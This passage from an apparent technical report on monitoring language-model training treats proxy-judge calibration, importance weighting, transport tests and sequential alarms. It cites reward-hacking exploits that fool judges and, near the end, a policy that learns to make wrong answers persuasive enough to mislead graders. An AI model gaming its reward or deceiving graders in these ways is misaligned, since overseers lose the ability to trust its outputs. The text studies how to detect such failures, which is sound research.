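The calibrated judge detected none of GPT-4o-mini's shortfall in pass rate and only 3.4 points of the buggy model's 31.4-point shortfall. It appears to have had very little ability to tell correct programs from faulty ones. Landesberg and Narayan put Youden's index for code correctness at 0.05, barely above chance. If a judge's scores carry no information about correctness, the best calibration assigns every program the original model's pass rate. The average residual is then the difference between the two models' pass rates.

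Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure for GPT-4o-mini to self-preference, since the judge was grading programs by the same model. Self-preference may have contributed, but an uninformative judge without it would have produced the same residual. The two successes are also less impressive than they look, since a constant guess of 87.4% would have passed the test for both policies, whose true pass rates were 87.2% and 87.4%.

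About 31% of the buggy model's programs scored below the 10th percentile of the original model's scores, where the calibration had few labels. Some of the buggy model's residual may therefore come from a poorly estimated calibration curve rather than a change in the relation.

None of these policies was rewarded for the judge's approval. Their instructions made the unhelpful and buggy models worse, and the calibrated judge's scores missed most of the buggy model's decline. If a model had instead become much better in ways the judge could not detect, the same calibration would have underrated it. The negative residuals are therefore not evidence that optimization selects for overrated outputs. The successes also do not show that a calibration would stay accurate under training against the judge, because that training selects on exactly the features the judge gets wrong.

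### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares human labels for outputs with the same proxy score, on the same prompts, before and after training against that proxy. In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi wrote that no study had directly measured how often a policy in training produces false positives that it can exploit. The following month, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tracked the share of outputs that were wrong but that the judge accepted over the course of training. Exploitation appeared only when the researchers had first taught the policy known flaws. Dividing this share by the share of all outputs that the judge accepts gives the fraction of accepted outputs that are wrong, which is a measurement of the gold-given-proxy relation.

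For a judge that only approves or rejects, the missing comparison would need few labels. Suppose accuracy among approved outputs falls from 75% to 55%, as in the earlier example where exploits displaced correct answers. Researchers would need to label about 85 approved outputs from each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the 5% significance level. If they also labelled some rejected outputs, they could apply the old rectifier, the Rogan–Gladen correction and the reweighted labels to the same run and compare all three with the truth. Until someone does this, the ordering of the three corrections under real training is a prediction from the theory.

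## Weighting old labels or buying new ones

A developer can correct the proxy without assuming anything about what a given proxy score means. They can keep the old labels and weight each by how much more or less often the new policy produces that exact output than the old policy did, or they can pay for labels on the new policy's outputs.

### Weights from output probabilities

Suppose the developer labelled outputs at checkpoint $a$ and now wants the average error at checkpoint $t$. Each old output gets the *importance weight*

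$$w(x) = \frac{\pi_t(x)}{\pi_a(x)}.$$

The weighted average error then has the right expected value, because the old probabilities cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_a[w\,E] \;=\; \sum_x \pi_a(x)\,\frac{\pi_t(x)}{\pi_a(x)}\,E(x) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_t[E].$$

If each output's gold score is fixed, any change of policy is covariate shift in the full output, so importance weighting works however strongly training favoured overrated outputs. It also works if training did not follow an exact tilt. For example, if exploits displace correct answers with the same proxy score, the exploits get larger weights because their probabilities have risen more.

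Angelopoulos and colleagues give this weighted version of PPI for cases in which the ratio is known. The ratio is unknown for most data, but a developer can calculate it for a language model because each checkpoint assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. The developer runs the old output through both checkpoints, sums the logarithms of the token probabilities for each, and takes the exponential of the difference. The prompt's probability cancels if the mix of prompts has not changed. The probabilities have to be those used in sampling, including any temperature setting or rule that drops unlikely tokens.

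The method needs overlap, meaning that the old policy could have produced every output the new one produces. Language models usually meet this condition in theory, since they give almost any string some positive probability. But if the old policy had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a particular output, a developer with 1,000 labeled samples from that policy will almost certainly have no label for it.

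When the policies differ a lot, a few old outputs get very large weights and the average depends almost entirely on them. The effective sample size measures this loss as the number of equally weighted labels that would be about as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \;=\; \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_a[w^2]} \;=\; \frac{n}{1+\chi^2}.$$

In the Gaussian example $\mathbb{E}_a[w^2] = e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, so 1,000 old labels lose their value quickly:

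| KL from the labelled checkpoint (nats) | Effective number of labels |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 980 |
| 0.1 | 819 |
| 1 | 135 |
| 4 | 0.3 |

Even these figures overstate what the labels are worth, because the formula ignores any relation between weights and errors, and here the most heavily weighted outputs also have errors far from the new average. If the developer rescales the weights to average one, the variance grows by a further factor of $1+\lambda^2$, so at 1 nat the 1,000 labels are worth about 68.

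The loss is also easy to miss. Developers estimate the effective sample size from the labels as $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which is never less than 1. At 4 nats the true effective sample size is 0.3, but the estimate is too high because the sample is probably missing the outputs that should carry most of the weight.

Long responses make matters worse because KL divergence adds up over tokens. An average shift of 0.01 nats per token comes to 4 nats over 400 tokens. The weights also respond to changes unrelated to the error. If training moves the policy toward British spelling, the effective sample size of the old labels falls even though the average error stays the same. Weights based only on the proxy score would avoid this problem, but using them would again require assuming that the way the gold score depends on the proxy score is stable.

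Weighting loses much less information when the shift involves a few broad groups. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on census data, sampling the unlabelled people with weights of 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. If half the labelled people were women, the importance weights are 1.6 and 0.4, and 100 weighted labels are about as informative as 74 unweighted ones. Weighted PPI needed 177 labels to detect a relation between age and income, compared with 282 for the ordinary method.

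In *Is novelty predictable?*, Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023) describe how searching for proteins that a model rates highly moves the candidates away from the model's training data. The further they move, the smaller the effective sample left after reweighting. One compromise they mention is tempering the weights to correct for only part of the shift.

For an exact tilt on one prompt, tempering raises the weights to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, which makes them proportional to $e^{\eta\lambda S}$. The developer is then estimating the average error of a policy tilted by only $\eta\lambda$, which is in effect an earlier checkpoint. In the Gaussian example with $\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, tempering raises the effective sample size from 135 to 607 but biases the estimate of the rectifier, giving 0.5 instead of 1.

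### Weighted estimates of five policies

Landesberg and Narayan tested importance weighting on the five policies in their Chatbot Arena test, weighting answers from the base model, Llama 3.3 70B, to estimate the quality of the other policies. They also tried smoothing the weights by replacing them with a combination of steadily rising and falling functions of the judge's score. The table shows how often each method ranked a pair of policies correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

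| Method | Effective sample size | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights on old answers | Under 1%, except for the clone | 38% |
| Smoothed weights on old answers | 82–99% | 47% |
| Calibrated judge scores on fresh answers | No weights needed | 94% |

Landesberg and Narayan expected smoothing to solve the problem. They attribute its failure to poor coverage, meaning that the base model rarely wrote the kind of answer that the other policies typically write. They counted an answer as typical of a policy if its average log-probability per token was within the range of the policy's most likely 90% of answers. The share of the base model's answers that were typical was 80% for the clone, 49% for the re-prompted model, 26% for the unhelpful model and 19% for the larger Llama. Landesberg and Narayan recommend using old answers only when this share is at least 70%.

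Poor coverage in this sense seems to account for less of the loss than uneven weights do. Their formula for the lowest achievable standard error multiplies a penalty for poor coverage by a penalty for uneven weights among the typical answers. For the three policies that differed from the base, the product was between 24 and 61, but the shares above imply a coverage penalty of only 1.3 to 2.1.

Smoothing hid that unevenness without supplying the missing information. For the unhelpful policy, the smoothed weights had an effective sample size of 85%, or a variance of 0.18. By the chi-squared bound, such weights can't move an average by more than 0.43 standard deviations, so the policy's estimate had to stay fairly close to the base model's average, however bad its answers were. A high effective sample size is reassuring only if the weights are the true probability ratios.

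The raw weights were also unreliable. The clone was the same model as the base, so its weights should all have been 1 and its effective sample size 100%, but the measured effective sample size was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan suspect differences in how the hosting service split text into tokens and random variation in its calculations, but they can't separate these effects from those of poor coverage. Developers who run their own checkpoints have more control over the calculation and can check it by reweighting a checkpoint's outputs to that same checkpoint, which should give weights of 1.

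### Retraining the reward model with weights

Developers can also use importance weights to improve the proxy itself. A reward model fitted to the base policy's answers becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from them. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refit the reward model during training without collecting any new labels:

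1. Fit a reward model to comparisons between pairs of answers from the starting policy, and train the policy against it.
2. Weight each old comparison by the product of its two answers' probability ratios, and fit a new reward model to the weighted comparisons.
3. Train the policy further against the new reward model, with the KL penalty now measured from the latest policy.
4. Repeat from step 2.

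Weighting matters because no reward model of the type being trained is right everywhere, so the fit has to favour some answers over others. With unlimited comparisons and bounded weights, the new reward model does as well on the current policy's answers as any model of its type can. With limited data, the guaranteed accuracy gets worse in proportion to the largest weight.

Ackermann and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. A 1-billion-parameter policy trained with ordinary PPO wrote summaries that beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. Their method raised this to 71.4% with two reward models and 73.6% with three. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences instead, their method with three reward models raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

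It is less clear that the weights produced these gains. Because each weight is a product of two ratios, the effective sample size in the Gaussian case falls as $e^{-4\,\mathrm{KL}}$. For the 278,496 comparisons, it would be about 5,100 at 1 nat and less than one at 4 nats. To limit the variance, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 in their language-model experiments. This turns a ratio of a million into 1.014, so the new reward models treated all the comparisons almost equally.

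Their own comparisons support this. In tests with one random seed, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of the time, and changing only the reference point of the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two reward models and 71.7% with three. Most of the gain therefore came with the new KL reference. Isolating the effect of the weights would require refitting the reward model with equal weights, which neither of their two partial versions did.

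The best evidence for weighting comes from a toy problem in which the policy chose points in a plane. That experiment used the full weights, and three rounds brought the policy close to the optimum while ordinary PPO stalled. In language models, the method also can't correct the score of an exploit that the starting policy never produced, because no old comparison contains it.

### Fresh labels and the transport test

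If the developer labels a random sample of the current policy's outputs, PPI is unbiased no matter how training changed the policy. Avoiding bias no longer depends on overlap, the judge's error rates or how gold labels relate to proxy scores.

Developers who fit a calibration curve to the fresh labels, instead of subtracting an average error, have to allow for uncertainty in the curve. In Landesberg and Narayan's tests, 95% intervals that treated the fitted curve as exact contained the true value only 15 to 52% of the time. Coverage rose to about 95% when they refitted the curve to many resampled versions of the data and added the average remaining error on labelled outputs.

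A *transport test* uses a smaller fresh sample to check whether an old calibration still works:

1. Fit a calibration to the old labels and freeze it. Call its prediction $f(x)$. For an ordinary rectifier, $f(x)$ is the proxy score minus the old average error.
2. Draw $m$ outputs at random from the new checkpoint, using the same mix of prompts.
3. Have graders label them without knowing which checkpoint they came from. Mixing in some old outputs will show whether the graders' standards have changed.
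4. Calculate each *residual*, $Y - f(x)$, and then the average residual and its standard error, $\mathrm{sd}/\sqrt m$.
5. If the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, stop using the old calibration.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy. When a policy fails, they advise recalibrating on labels for that policy or reporting no absolute quality level. When they tested four policies at once, they lowered the significance level from 0.05 to 0.0125 because running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm.

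The number of labels depends on the smallest drift worth detecting. To detect a drift of $\delta$ standard deviations with 80% power at the 5% level, the developer needs

$$m \;=\; \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2} \;\approx\; \frac{7.85}{\delta^2}.$$

| Drift (standard deviations of the residual) | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 |
| 0.2 | 196 |
| 0.1 | 785 |

In the PPI example, the error's standard deviation was 0.15 and the drift was 0.09, or 0.6 standard deviations, so 22 labels would have been enough to detect the drift. But the formula assumes the old calibration is exact. If the old rectifier also came from only 200 labels, the smallest drift that 200 new labels can detect rises from 0.2 to 0.28 standard deviations.

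Passing the test doesn't show that the drift is zero. A policy with a drift of 0.1 standard deviations passes a 200-label test about 71% of the time, and a developer who then keeps the old calibration keeps that bias. Reporting the average residual with its interval, or adding it to the calibrated estimate, is safer. Adding it produces a PPI estimate that uses the test labels as fresh labels and is valid whether or not the policy passes.

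Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing the residuals separately in ten bands of predicted quality to catch errors that cancel in the average. With 200 labels, each band has only 20, so after correcting for ten tests, a band's test can reliably detect only drifts of about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

### Rare exploits and labels from the top scores

Random samples often miss rare, severe errors. Suppose one output in a thousand is so harmful that the proxy overrates it by 20 points, on a scale where ordinary outputs score between 0 and 1. These outputs raise the average error by 0.02. A sample of 200 labels misses all of them 82% of the time, and the quality estimate is then typically 0.02 too high, an error the confidence interval doesn't reflect. If the sample includes one such output, it adds 0.1 to the rectifier and makes the estimate much too low. Almost every estimate is therefore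 too high or too low, although the estimates are right on average. A 95% chance of finding at least one such output requires about 3,000 labels.

Labeling only the highest-scoring outputs gives a biased rectifier, though a developer may want to do so because exploits earn high proxy scores. Suppose the average error is 0.30 in the top tenth of outputs and 0.10 in the rest, so the overall average is 0.12. Labels from the top tenth alone give a rectifier of 0.30 and a quality estimate that is 0.18 too low. Reweighting can't correct this, because the remaining outputs could not have been selected for labeling.

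The developer can still favour the top scores by giving every output a known, positive chance of selection and dividing by that chance. With 10,000 outputs, 100 labels might go to the top 1,000 and 100 to the other 9,000. Each top label then stands for 10 outputs and each of the others for 90, which gives

$$\frac{100\times 10\times 0.30 \;+\; 100\times 90\times 0.10}{10{,}000} \;=\; 0.12.$$

Zou and colleagues show that PPI belongs to this family of estimators, as the case where every output has the same chance of selection. Stratified PPI is another member. Landesberg and Narayan also recommend dividing by the selection probabilities when some outputs are more likely to be labelled than others.

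If 10 of the 10,000 outputs are exploits and all 10 score in the top tenth, this scheme finds at least one about 65% of the time, compared with 18% for 200 labels spread evenly. If the exploits have middling scores, it does worse than spreading the labels evenly.

### Keeping recent labels

Weighting works well between neighbouring checkpoints, though it fails between distant ones. In the Gaussian example, moving from $\lambda = 1.9$ to 2.0 raises the average error by 0.1, enough to make an unweighted confidence interval from 200 labels unreliable. The KL divergence between the two checkpoints is only 0.01 nats, so importance weights remove the bias and leave the 200 old labels about as informative as 196 new ones.

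This suggests labelling a few outputs at every checkpoint and reweighting the recent labels to match the current one. Suppose the developer collects 40 labels at each of $\lambda = 1.6$, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0. Pooling them without weights gives a rectifier that is 0.2 too small at $\lambda = 2$. Weighting removes this bias and leaves an effective sample size of about 179 out of 200. If the labels came from $\lambda = 0$, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 instead, the effective sample size would be only about 70, and more than half of it would come from the newest 40 labels.

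Taking small steps doesn't make very old labels useful, because multiplying the weights over twenty small steps gives the same ratio as one large step. A label from $\lambda = 0$ is still nearly worthless at $\lambda = 2$. The developer has to keep buying labels, but can buy fewer at a time. Labelling 200 outputs at each of 40 checkpoints requires 8,000 labels, while labelling 40 at each requires 1,600 and gives nearly the same precision after the first few batches.

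Real runs will usually save less than this. Language-model checkpoints may be much more than 0.01 nats apart, and some of that distance comes from changes unrelated to the error. Numerical noise also reduces the effective sample size, as it apparently did for Landesberg and Narayan's clone. Calculating the weights needs no new labels, so developers can measure both effects before deciding how many labels to buy.

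### Repeated checks with a limited false-alarm rate

A developer who tests 40 checkpoints at the 5% level has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and there is no drift. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) introduces a test for continuous monitoring whose chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit. The test ignores changes in a model's inputs or outputs unless they increase its average loss by more than a set tolerance, and it can use labels that arrive late.

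Their test uses only labelled data. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, added PPI to get more from each label. They designed the method for deployed models, but it can also follow a training run. If gold and proxy scores both lie between 0 and 1, the loss can be $1 - Y$, and the procedure is as follows:

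1. Before training, calculate an upper confidence bound on the base policy's average loss.
2. At each check, draw new labelled and unlabelled outputs from the current policy and estimate its loss with PPI.
3. Average this estimate with those from all earlier checks, and calculate a lower confidence bound that is valid for all checks at once.
4. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance.

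If each of the two bounds may fail with probability 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however bad the judge is. A bad judge only delays real alarms. The developer may adjust how much the estimate relies on the proxy, but only based on earlier checks. In tests that included monitoring a language model with an LLM judge, Zhang and colleagues detected harmful changes sooner than with labels alone. Some monitors use no labels, but their guarantees depend on hard-to-verify assumptions about the model that fills in the missing labels.

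For a training run, the method's main weakness is that it tests the average loss over all checks so far. Quality often rises before it falls, so early gains can hide a later collapse. Suppose the base policy's loss is 0.40, the tolerance is 0.05, and the loss during training is 0.30 for the first 20 checks and 0.60 after that. The running average doesn't exceed the 0.45 threshold until more than 20 further checks have passed, so we couldn't justify an earlier alarm even with unlimited labels.

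Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a way to detect such a change sooner by starting a new test at every check and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. With so many tests, the developer can no longer set a fixed limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and has to control the average time until one instead.

### Whether fresh labels are enough

One could argue that drift matters little if developers label often enough to see the gap between proxy and gold scores grow, stop the run, and go back to the best saved checkpoint. This argument has considerable merit because the largest failures are the easiest to detect. If half of a policy's outputs are lone brackets submitted as answers, a random sample of ten labeled outputs will include at least one of them 99.9% of the time.

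The developer doesn't need to find the exact peak either, because missing a difference that is too small to detect near the peak doesn't matter much. In the invented best-of-n example, stopping at $d = 2$ or $d = 3$ instead of at the peak lowers the gold score by only 0.05.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest estimate brings back the optimizer's curse. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each estimate has a half-width of 0.017, the highest estimate is about 0.013 too high on average. Labelling a new sample from the chosen checkpoint removes this bias.

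Grading time is more of an obstacle. At ten minutes per label, 8,000 labels take more than 1,300 hours, and 1,600 still take about 270. Specialist work, such as checking medical advice or long proofs, can take much longer per label.

Graders also take time, and training continues while they work. If $\lambda$ rises by 0.1 a day in the Gaussian example and grading takes two days, the newest rectifier is 0.2 too small for the current policy. Pausing the run avoids this but leaves expensive hardware idle. If the run continues, an exploit can come to dominate the policy's outputs before the labels that would reveal it arrive. The developer can then go back to a saved checkpoint and lose only computing time, provided no one has released the model in the meantime.

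More labels cannot help if the policy has learned to mislead the graders. Suppose a model's true accuracy stays at 0.60 and graders approve every correct answer. At the start they also approve 10% of wrong answers, so the average label is 0.64. If training makes wrong answers more persuasive and graders then approve 30% of them, the average label rises to 0.72. This would show up as an improvement in fresh-label PPI, and a transport test can pass if the proxy has learned the graders' mistakes.

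The developer can treat the ordinary labels as a second proxy and have experts recheck a random subset with more time, reference answers or tools. The average difference between the graders' and experts' labels then serves as another rectifier. If the policy is learning to win the graders' approval, that rectifier also goes out of date during training, so the experts also need to check fresh outputs.
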